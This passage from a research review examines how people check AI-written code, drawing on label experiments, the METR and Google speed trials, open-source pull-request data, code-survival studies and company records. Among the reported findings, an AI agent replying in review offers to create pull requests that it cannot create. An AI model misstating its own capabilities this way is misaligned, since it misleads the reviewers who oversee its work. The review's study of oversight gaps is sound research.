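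The researchers measured fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between them. Short jumps suggest close, line-by-line reading. Participants looked at labeled code for longer, about 5 extra seconds on a passage that normally took 15, and 15 extra seconds (60% longer) on a more complex 25-line passage. The length of their jumps did not change, which suggests they were not reading more closely. Some of the extra time may have come from comparing the code with the prompt, since several participants looked back and forth between them.

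Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found, so it remains unclear whether the extra seconds helped. Of the 32 participants, 20 said the label had not changed how they reviewed. The other 12 adjusted what they looked for, with those who trusted AI more concentrating on style and consistency and those who trusted it less checking the logic. Reviewers who trust AI more could miss serious faults if they are wrong about where it makes mistakes.

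Older studies discussed by Khojah and colleagues found stronger reactions. In one by Bertram and colleagues, reviewers who believed a machine had written a patch looked less at the code and more at its tests. Tang and colleagues studied 28 students repairing AI-written code, and those who knew an AI had written it searched more. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), they also did better on some measures. Being told that an AI wrote the code may help people more when they are repairing it than when they are deciding whether to accept it.

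Reviewers report a much larger difference in how they treat AI-authored and human-authored code than any of the recent label experiments found in people's behavior. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 65% reported less initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human ones. When still uncertain about a change, 19% said they would withhold approval if a human wrote it, and 44% if an AI did. But each respondent saw the two versions of a question on the same page, with the human version first, which encourages contrasting answers.

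### Workload

None of these experiments varied the reviewers' workload. This is the largest gap in the experimental evidence, because the worry about AI output is mostly about its volume. A suitable trial would randomly assign reviewers to longer or shorter queues of AI-written changes with planted defects and compare detection rates. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still listed controlled studies of reviewer fatigue and automation bias as future work.

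The closest evidence is observational. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in open-source projects during 2025. The approval rate rose from 30% in the earlier part of each person's record to 37% in the later part. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Meanwhile, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 38% in January to 29% in June.

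Yu and colleagues think that growing workloads made reviewers approve by reflex. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely. The pattern fits this explanation, but improving agents could also have produced it, because better code gives reviewers fewer problems to comment on. The companies behind the agents updated them during 2025, and the researchers did not measure code quality over time. They did not measure workload directly either, and the longer waits could reflect when agents submitted their changes.

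AI review may not be enough to relieve overloaded code reviewers. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This is only a correlation, and the developers with the most to review may be the most likely to use AI for it.

### Overconfidence in security-related code

In 2022 Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford University published a widely cited experiment in which 47 participants did security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the people with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that the tasks were in Python, JavaScript and C, and that some ways of prompting, such as giving more context and rephrasing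 requests, were associated with better results. The participants were writing code, but they also had to judge the assistant's suggestions, so they could rely on it too much, just as a reviewer could.

Later studies have had mixed results on whether programmers who use AI models write less secure code, although *HiLDe* (2025) describes them as confirming that this is often the case. In 2023 Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues reported on 58 students who wrote a small program in C, and those with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. In a study of 25 participants, Owura Asare and colleagues found that access to GitHub Copilot was associated with more secure solutions on a harder problem and made no difference on an easier one. All of these samples are small and the assistants are old, so the studies are poor evidence of how secure AI-written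 code is now. The finding on confidence has held up better, since Kaufman and Murali's participants were also about equally sure of themselves whether they were right or wrong.

### Tests, context and stakes

Reviewers at work have automated tests, knowledge of the codebase and a personal stake in not approving something broken. Participants in these experiments mostly had none of these, so it is unclear how well the results apply to real review.

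Tests would catch some of these errors. A single test with a repeated number would have exposed the faulty assertion about has_close_elements. Khojah and colleagues deliberately left out tests so that participants would read the code. Tufano and colleagues supplied tests and let developers run the programs, but the developers still missed half of the planted issues. Tests catch only the errors they cover, so reviewers still have to find the rest. Tests written by an AI also offer less protection, because they consist of assertions like the ones Kaufman and Murali's participants misjudged.

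Familiarity should help real reviewers, since Czerwonka and colleagues found that the share of useful comments doubled by a reviewer's third look at the same code. A team that knows its system may therefore detect more errors than the 49% or 50% found on unfamiliar code. However, the complexity of real changes should lower detection, since participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

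The effect of stakes is harder to guess. Some of the Microsoft engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so Butler and colleagues made at least one comment compulsory partway through. People who feared causing an incident might have looked harder. On the other hand, Kaufman and Murali gave participants only ten assertions and asked whether each was correct, while an engineer with a queue of pull requests and a deadline gets no such prompting. Reviewers do miss bugs in real work. Yang and colleagues collected 500 open-source bugs that had escaped review and were found only after the merge. They collected 500 bugs that reviewers had caught as a separate sample, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

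The percentages in these experiments are therefore weak guides to what a particular team catches. The calculation from Kaufman and Murali's rates illustrates how such a check behaves, but doesn't estimate its value at a company. Comparisons within an experiment should be more reliable, because both groups had the same limitations. It is plausible that developers at work also search mainly where an AI reviewer has pointed, and that a fluent explanation doesn't make them better judges. But even comparisons can change as people gain experience with AI. For example, the penalty for disclosing AI use apparently changed among reviewers who had adopted AI themselves.

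## Randomized trials of developer speed

Trials of developer speed are closer to ordinary work than experiments with planted errors, since in some of them developers do tasks they would have done anyway. The trials mostly measure time, not errors, but that time includes any checking developers do before they hand over their work, so the results give some idea of how long it takes to check AI output.

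### Sixteen developers on their own projects

The best-known trial comes from METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 contributors to large open-source projects through 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, took about two hours each.

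Each developer listed tasks and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. For each task, developers submitted a pull request, usually for another contributor to review, and reported how many minutes they had worked before and after the review.

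By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, so the researchers adjusted for difficulty using the developers' own forecasts:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the forecast of the time needed without AI. The effect of AI on time, e^β − 1, was +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%), so developers were slower with AI. Self-reported times can mislead, but for the same tasks, the lengths of the screen recordings implied a 25% slowdown and the self-reports implied 24%.

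The result applies to early 2025 tools used by developers who knew their code very well. Developers lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best, and lost none on tasks where they had expected AI to save at least a third of the time. These subgroups are small, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one of them.

### What checking cost

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated. When they rejected one, they either tried another prompt or gave up. One developer spent at least an hour trying with AI before discarding everything and writing the code alone.

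Three-quarters of the developers said they typically read every line of the AI code they used, rather than skimming it or only checking that its outputs were right. All reported modifying the code in some way, and 56% said they usually made major changes, such as restructuring it or deleting parts. They were evidently more careful than some of the students who used an agent in Balepur and colleagues' experiment.

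On the 44 AI-allowed tasks with usable, labeled screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes, so the task would still take about 108 minutes if reviewing and cleanup took no time. Developers also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers (about 4%) and sitting idle.

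The 9% probably understates the time developers spent checking AI-written code. The people labeling the recordings counted testing and debugging separately, although running the code is one way to check it. They also started with the shorter recordings, and many developers did not record the small changes they made after a review.

After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes working on their pull requests when they had been allowed to use AI and 9 minutes when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. This time is the trial's closest measure of the quality of the submitted work, because developers usually have more to fix when reviewers find more problems. Becker and colleagues also looked at the pull requests and saw no drop in quality with AI.

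However, the trial counted only the author's time and not the reviewer's, so it would miss any checking that AI shifted from authors to reviewers. Developers wrote 47% more code with AI for each hour of forecast work, which would give reviewers more to read, though this difference may also be due to chance (p = 0.16). There are signs of such a shift in company data. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that review times rose after firms adopted coding agents.

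### Perceived and measured speed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers a 38% reduction.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they misjudged the effect of AI. One likely reason is that they did each task only once, so they couldn't compare how long it took with and without AI. Some also said that working with AI felt like less effort, and people may remember effort better than time. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor.

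The gap casts doubt on developers' other reports about working with AI, including how carefully they check its output. The share who read every line comes from the same exit survey as the mistaken 20% estimate. Companies often evaluate AI tools with similar surveys. *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026) describes a five-month trial of Anthropic's coding agent in which 89.4% of respondents said it made them more efficient and 73.4% of the feedback reported better code quality. The researchers sent six surveys to 500 people and got 405 responses in total, a rate of about 14%. People who like a tool may be more likely to answer.

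However, developers who feel faster are sometimes right. The students to whom Balepur and colleagues gave a coding agent did finish sooner. They preferred the agent even though they reported understanding their code less well, so at least some of them knew that working faster had left them understanding less.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust this kind of trial to measure the effect of AI.

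The experiment covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, who came from a wider range of projects, the estimated reduction is 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero. Some people still presented the 18% as a proven gain, a claim that *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) disputes.

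The design requires developers to do about half of their tasks without AI, and by late 2025 many were unwilling to do so. Some declined to take part. Among those METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction.

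A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the estimate. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, seven take 95 minutes and three take 30, so AI saves about a quarter of the total time. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the study, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%.

Other problems made the times hard to interpret. Developers running agents often worked on something else while they waited, and had trouble saying how long a task had taken. One participant finished none of the no-AI tasks. Some participants said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote.

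METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a speedup of about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favor large gains, compared with 6% in METR's data as a whole.

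Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2025 slowdown is no guide to how fast developers work with AI today. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated by November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with most of the acceleration.

### Fixed tasks and company experiments

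METR is considering several other designs. It could assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. That would prevent developers from withholding particular tasks, but people who refuse to work without AI would still not take part. It could pay more for shorter experiments, which might persuade more developers to follow the rules. Or it could give everyone the same task.

Google had already run a trial with a fixed task in the summer of 2024. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, recruited 96 Google engineers and gave a randomly chosen half three AI features that completed code as they typed, adapted code they pasted and wrote code from a description. Everyone had to extend the same unfamiliar change, which had ten files and 474 lines, so that a fictional product would log its messages. The task was complete when all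 tests passed.

Engineers with AI took an average of 96 minutes, and those without it took 114. After adjusting for factors such as seniority, Paradis and colleagues estimate that AI reduced the time by 21%, but the true effect could be anywhere from 40% less time to 3% more. They also note that they were evaluating their own company's tools.

| Trial | Participants | AI tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
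|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers, one set task | Mid-2024 | −21% | −40% to +3% |
| Becker and colleagues, first experiment | 16 developers, own tasks | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| METR, returning developers | 10 developers, own tasks | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| METR, new developers | 47 developers, own tasks | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The Google engineers gained time while METR's first group of developers lost it, and better AI cannot explain the difference because the Google engineers had older tools. They didn't know the code, which left more for the AI to help with. They also had an easier standard to meet, because their code had to pass tests but not satisfy a reviewer. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests by recent AI agents that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified,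 a benchmark built from real open-source problems. An engineer who stops when the tests pass may leave out work that a maintainer would require.

Paradis and colleagues suspect that checking also affected the size of the gain at Google. Engineers who spent at least five hours a day on code seemed to benefit more from AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. They think this may be because the tools required a lot of verifying and editing, which is easier for people who work with code all day.

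Other experiments at companies have measured output instead of time. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarizes three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those with access to GitHub Copilot completed 26% more tasks. Pull requests per week rose 13% to 22% at Microsoft and about 8% at Accenture. Becker and colleagues object that developers can submit more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. This would give reviewers more pull requests but not necessarily more code to read, so these counts are also a poor measure of reviewers' workload.

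METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), is a pilot from November in which participants worked with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Giving everyone AI avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it, but the experiment only compares one model with another. Because a computer can time a script, this task probably depends less on human judgment than most software work does.

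### Time saved by checking less

Time measurements alone cannot distinguish a developer who writes faster from one who checks less. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand, and with AI a developer has working code after 50. A developer who then spends 30 minutes reading the code closely saves 20%, while one who skims it in 10 minutes saves 40%, so a speed trial would make skimming look like the better way to use AI. Any defects missed by skimming would turn up later, after the timing had ended.

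Developers may well trade careful checking for speed. In Oertel and colleagues' study, participants spent little of the time they saved with AI on checking the result. METR's returning developers were measured as slower with AI in the first experiment and were likely faster in the second, less than a year later. Better models that leave less to fix could explain this change, but so could less careful reading. METR reported times for the second experiment but not how closely developers read the code.

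In Becker and colleagues' first trial, human reviewers on the developers' projects checked contributions against high standards. Becker and colleagues write that merged pull requests in these projects rarely contain mistakes. But they didn't plant defects in the code or report how many bugs were found after merging, so a task would have counted as finished even if both the author and the reviewer had missed a defect. This could happen often, given how many planted defects reviewers missed in the pre-AI experiments. The recorded time also excludes any effect on whoever maintains the code next, although Borg and colleagues found little sign of extra work when other developers extended small AI-assisted features.

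Researchers can measure errors and time together. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a study at a robotics company that timed developers on six tasks. One task was to debug a program containing eight planted errors, and the team lead counted how many each developer fixed. Planting errors in AI-written code would show how many minutes people spend reviewing it and what share of the errors they catch.

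Trials with such varied measures are hard to combine. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used five. They conclude that AI assistants can support productivity but that the evidence doesn't yet justify a simple answer for every setting.

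## Who reviews AI-written changes in open-source projects

Speed trials end when developers finish a task, but public repositories also record what other people do with the code. On GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, anyone can look up a pull request, the comments on it, the decision and every later edit to the code. Researchers have used these records to study how much AI-written code gets reviewed, what feedback reviewers give and what happens to the code after the merge. The records don't list the defects reviewers missed, so researchers can't use them to calculate the share of defects that reviewers catch.

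### Identifying AI-written code

GitHub does not record whether a person or an AI wrote a given line, so researchers rely on the traces that AI tools leave. Several studies draw on AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code. The traces include an agent's account as the sender, a working copy whose name begins with the agent's usual prefix, and a line crediting the agent as co-author. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) searched for similar signs in individual commits (saved sets of edits) and found traces of 29 AI tools.

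AIDev's rules for identifying agents' pull requests seldom misclassify human work. Rahman and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, audited 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. Agents had made substantive changes in 89% of them, and people had written 6%.

The opposite mistake, counting AI-written changes as human-written, is harder to measure. A developer who pastes code from a chat window or deletes the co-author line leaves no sign of AI use in the pull request. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) removed 1,044 pull requests from AIDev's human sample after finding that bots or AI agents had created them, but they could identify only those with visible signs. Disclosure is mostly voluntary. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories,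 and about half of those policies required contributors to disclose AI use.

Hidden AI use makes AI-written and human-written pull requests look more alike than they are. If 30% of the pull requests counted as human are AI-written, a true difference of 10 percentage points in the code will show up as 7. Comparisons of how reviewers respond to visible AI authorship are less affected, because reviewers can't see the hidden cases either.

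### How many changes people review

Duma and colleagues counted reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). They found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of those with a review, 59% were reviewed only by AI agents, 10% only by people, and 31% by both. People therefore visibly took part in reviewing 16% of all the pull requests.

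Many human-written pull requests get no recorded review either, so these numbers alone don't show that reviewers neglect AI-written code. Duma and colleagues therefore also compared AI-written and human-written pull requests within repositories that had both.

| | Agent-written, all popular repositories | Agent-written, repositories with both kinds | Human-written, repositories with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
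| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI reviewers | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Any visible human part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the same repositories, agent-written pull requests got a review slightly more often than human-written ones, and people took part about equally often in both. The 61% comes mainly from the other repositories, where about 74% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review. AIDev took its human sample only from repositories with more than 500 stars, so the others include many smaller projects. Some of these may have a single maintainer who directs the agent and has no colleague to review the code. Whether a pull request gets a review therefore seems to depend more on the project than on whether an AI wrote the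 code.

People took part in agent-written and human-written pull requests at similar rates, but they seem to have paid less attention to the agent-written ones. On those, 26% of people's comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on human-written ones. Excluding these and other commands to automated tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one. Both figures include brief remarks such as "looks good to me". In the terms of the simple model, coverage was about the same, but the detection rate may have been lower for agent-written pull requests.

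Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without a comment as unreviewed, although a maintainer may have read and approved it silently. They also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

Human review of agent-written changes may have become more common since then. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed merged pull requests over time in a different dataset. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written ones, which stayed at about 14%.

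That improvement depends partly on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had told the agent to make it, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. Agent-written changes get independent review more often than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less often if the developer counts as the author. Both choices are defensible, because a developer who did not write the code can look at it with some distance but will also tend to share the agent's misunderstanding of the task if the developer's instructions caused it.

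Agarwal and colleagues contrast their trend with the one Yu and colleagues found, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience with agents. The two findings are compatible, because projects could be sending more agent-written changes to human reviewers while each reviewer looks less closely.

### What reviewers talk about

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 conversations about specific blocks of changed code in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. AI reviewers started 56% of them. People started 6,519 conversations about agent-written code and 116,874 about human-written code. In the 928 cases where an AI reviewed agent-written code, the agent was nearly always reviewing its own work.

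Conversations that people started about agent-written code had 11.8% more comments than those about human-written code. This could mean that reviewers were more careful, or that agents prolonged the discussion. Two-thirds of the conversations about agent-written code continued past the human reviewer's opening comments, with the agent replying. In one example, the agent offered to create pull requests, and the reviewer had to work out that it couldn't.

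Questions about what a change does, or why, also made up a smaller share of people's opening comments on agent-written code (17%) than on human-written code (31%). Zhong and colleagues suggest that reviewers are more inclined to ask fellow developers about their intentions. The difference matters for cognitive debt because such questions are one way a team learns about its own program. AI reviewers did little to make up for it, since more than 95% of their comments were about defects or improvements to the code.

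### How useful AI reviewers are

Developers adopted 56.5% of code suggestions from people in these conversations and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. For suggestions about defects, the rates were 54% and 17%. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit in the same pull request made the line closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the project then merged the change.

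The adoption rate understates how often the AI reviewers found a real problem. In a sample of 383 unadopted suggestions, 29% were wrong, but for another 24% the developers fixed the problem in a different way. Still, someone has to read all of the suggestions, and the AI reviewers made 88,011, compared with 25,673 from people. Their comments were also about seven times as long as people's, relative to the code. Developers did not reply in 85% to 87% of the conversations that AI reviewers started.

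In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied agent-written pull requests in the AIDev dataset that had drawn comments but no formal approval or request for changes. Projects merged 45% and abandoned 35% of the 281 that only automated reviewers had commented on, compared with 68% and 22% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that automated reviewers should not replace human ones.

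The difference doesn't show that human review makes a pull request better. Maintainers are more likely to comment on changes that interest them, so pull requests with only automated comments may include many that nobody wanted. To explain why the 98 pull requests were abandoned, Chowdhury and colleagues searched their comments for words associated with serious problems, and found few on most of the pull requests. But they didn't do the same for merged pull requests, so useless comments may have been just as common on those. The most frequent automated reviewer among the 98 was GitHub's security scanner, not a general AI reviewer.

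A merge rate is also a poor measure of quality, because a strict reviewer may lower it by rejecting bad changes and a careless one may raise it. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) measures speed and quality separately in 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects. In projects that had adopted AI agents as reviewers, agent involvement was associated with faster decisions but not with better review quality.

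### CodeRabbit's count of issues

CodeRabbit, a company that sells an AI reviewer, is the source of the widely quoted figure that AI-written pull requests contain 1.7 times as many issues as human-written ones. According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, CodeRabbit used automated tools to review 470 open-source pull requests. Of these, 320 were labeled as co-written by AI, and CodeRabbit treated the other 150 as human-written. The tools reported an average of 10.83 issues per AI pull request and 6.45 per human one.

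Tools reported the issues in this count, and people did not confirm that they were defects. The count includes formatting and naming problems, and even its severe categories look inflated. The tools reported 240 critical issues per 100 human-written pull requests, which is hard to believe for working projects. The comparison is also per pull request, not per line, so if the AI pull requests were longer, that could explain part of the ratio. Undisclosed AI use among the 150 pull requests counted as human-written would lower the ratio.

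CodeRabbit also has a commercial interest in concluding that AI-written code needs more review. The direction of the result may well be right, since logic errors and missing error handling were more common in the AI pull requests. But the ratio doesn't measure how many more defects reach users, which depends on what reviewers and tests catch.

### How long AI-written code survives

If code is poor, developers should need to change it soon after merging it. Industry reports of rising "churn", meaning code that developers rewrite or delete within two weeks, led some people to suspect that AI-written code is disposable. Rahman and Shihab, of Concordia University, tested this with survival analysis, a statistical method from medicine. They measured how long each line of code lasted after a project merged it, until a later commit changed or deleted it. Lines still untouched at the end of 2025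 counted as having survived until then.

Their model estimates a hazard ratio, HR:

rate of change for AI-written lines = HR × rate of change for human-written lines

The rate applies at any given moment to the lines that nobody has changed yet. If HR is below 1, AI-written code lasts longer.

The first version of the study covered 210,184 lines in 201 projects. Developers had changed 53.9% of the agent-written lines and 69.3% of the human-written ones, a difference of 15.4 percentage points. A version revised in November 2026 puts the shares at 28.0% and 34.5%, a difference of 6.5 points (confidence interval 1.7 to 10.7), with a hazard ratio of 0.83.

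The revised analysis leaves out third-party code that projects copied in, which made up 34% of the human-written lines but less than 4% of the agent-written ones. It also compares lines only within the same project and gives each pull request equal weight. If every line counts equally, a few very large pull requests dominate the result and the difference could be due to chance. Agent-written code lasted longer because of Copilot and Codex. Code from Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks with little supervision, lasted about as long as human-written code.

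*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) summarizes several conflicting results from other teams. Popescu and colleagues found that human-written lines last longer than lines from any agent they studied. Xia and Miller found similar survival overall, but agent-written code received bug fixes at a 49% higher rate than human-written code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of needing a fix within 30 days were 1.6 times as high for agent-written pull requests as for human-written ones.

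To see how much of this disagreement comes from method, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab ran 88 versions of the analysis on the same code. They varied choices such as how to track a line that moves and whether renaming a variable counts as a change. In almost every version, code written by Copilot and the other supervised agents lasted at least as long as human-written code. Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of 22 versions when they treated lines from the same project as independent of each other, but in only 3 when they accounted for one commit often changing many lines at once. That was no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

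### Sound code or neglected code

If supervised agents' code does last longer, the reason may be that it is sound, or that developers leave it alone because they don't understand it, don't want to risk breaking it, or don't care about the feature. Rahman and Shihab acknowledge that developers tend not to edit code they didn't write and that defects can take a long time to surface.

They tried to settle the question by looking at why developers changed the code. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agent-written code and 32.5% of those that changed human-written code, a difference too small to suggest many hidden defects. But this test covers only code that somebody changed, so it can't test the second explanation, that developers are reluctant to touch the rest.

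The timing of later edits is at least as consistent with developers neglecting agent-written code as with that code being sound. In the first two weeks after the merge, developers changed agent-written and human-written lines at the same rate. Over the following months, they changed the agent-written lines less often, and the difference grew. If the agents' code had fewer bugs, some of the difference should have appeared early, when people first ran it. About a quarter of the difference disappeared after Rahman and Shihab adjusted for how often developers had recently changed each file, so part of it comes from where the code is.

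Flawed AI-written code can remain in a project. Liu and colleagues collected 302,600 AI-written commits from about 6,300 repositories and ran automated code checkers on the files before and after each commit. They attributed a warning to the AI if it appeared only afterward, on a line the commit had changed. They found 484,366 such issues, and 22.7% of those they tracked were still in the latest version of the code.

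Most of these issues are minor. About 89% are "code smells", patterns that make a program harder to maintain without making it wrong. Only 7.5% to 14.8% of commits, depending on the tool, introduced any issue, so those that did must have introduced more than ten each on average. The study tracked only AI-written commits, so there is no human rate to compare with the 22.7%. An issue can also disappear because someone deleted the file without noticing the problem.

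In one clear example of a missed bug, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant in Intel's librealsense, software for depth-sensing cameras, but never defined the constant. This caused an error when the program ran, and a maintainer fixed it over three weeks later. An automated checker can find this kind of mistake without analyzing what the program does, so a project doesn't need closer human reading to catch it.

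### What reviewers say they do

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* and a paper by Rahman and colleagues, both from October 2026, describe how reviewers approach AI-written pull requests. Rahman and colleagues found lower initial trust in AI-authored changes. Both papers report on 239 practitioners from 31 countries with the same mix of experience, evidently from a single survey, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

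Respondents said they rely more on their own reasoning when an AI wrote the code. When asked what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough, 41% chose tests of the risky behavior for human-written changes, compared with 24% for AI-written ones. The share who chose working through the critical cases themselves was 28.5% for human-written changes and 55% for AI-written ones. They also said they would run AI-written code themselves more readily and spend less of their time on the pull request's description.

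This shift makes sense if the same agent wrote the code and the tests, because both may contain the same misunderstanding. But it makes the check depend on the reviewer's judgment, and participants in Kaufman and Murali's experiment accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw.

Among reviewers, 78% also reported an increase in pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Many now screen submissions before reading them closely. Two-thirds of respondents require passing tests first, and 65% are more likely to postpone or skip a pull request if it has a vague, AI-generated description. Only 8% said they try to review everything fairly regardless of such signs.

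Survey respondents report stricter reviewing than the records show. In Duma and colleagues' data, people commented less on the content of agent-written changes than on the content of human-written ones. Reviewers may overstate their care, or they may have become stricter since the AIDev pull requests, which date from before August 2025. People who answer a long survey about reviewing AI code may also care more about reviewing it than most people do.

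### Limits on contributions

Producing a plausible contribution now takes very little effort, but checking one still takes an expert's time, and volunteers do much of that checking in open-source projects. Some projects have responded by restricting or rejecting AI-generated contributions, and others allow them only if a person understands the change and takes responsibility for it.

The best-known case involves reports of security flaws, not code. Curl, a data-transfer program built into many other products, used to run a bug bounty that paid people for reporting genuine vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments in January 2026 because the small team was spending too much time on worthless reports, many of them AI-generated. Without the money, people had less reason to send reports they hadn't checked. The payments had also attracted real findings, and the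 project gave up some of those to protect its reviewers' time.

Projects that screen pull requests face a similar trade-off with new contributors. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Afroz and colleagues followed 294 repositories and estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors had fallen 18% below what it would otherwise have been. One respondent to the survey had stopped writing "long educational comments" on pull requests that looked like unedited AI output, and now asks newcomers to show that they understand a change before helping them with it. This saves reviewers' time, but beginners who understand their code may get less teaching just because it looks AI-written.

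## Review time, output and defects in companies that adopt AI

Public repositories rarely show how long engineers spent reviewing a change or whether the finished software failed, but companies keep better records of both. The largest analysis of such records is by Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists who used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million events, including code changes, tasks and calendar entries, at 718 firms since January 2021.

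### Comparing early and late adopters

Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, researchers can separate the effect of the tools from other changes. Suppose one company gives its developers a coding agent in June and another waits until December. Between spring and autumn, weekly pull requests rise from 100 to 140 at the first company and from 100 to 110 at the second. The second company's increase of 10 indicates how much the first company's number would have risen without the agent, so the estimated effect of the agent is the remaining 30 pull requests a week. Economists call this design difference-in-differences. With hundreds of firms, each one serves as a comparison for the earlier adopters until it adopts AI itself.

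The key assumption is that, without AI, early adopters, late adopters and non-adopters would have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton defend it by noting that a company has to gather information, get security and legal approval and run a small trial before it buys such tools. The time this takes varies a lot, plausibly for reasons unrelated to how fast the company is growing. If companies that hurried through these steps reorganized their engineering teams at the same time, the assumption would fail, and the estimated effect of AI would include the effects of the reorganization.

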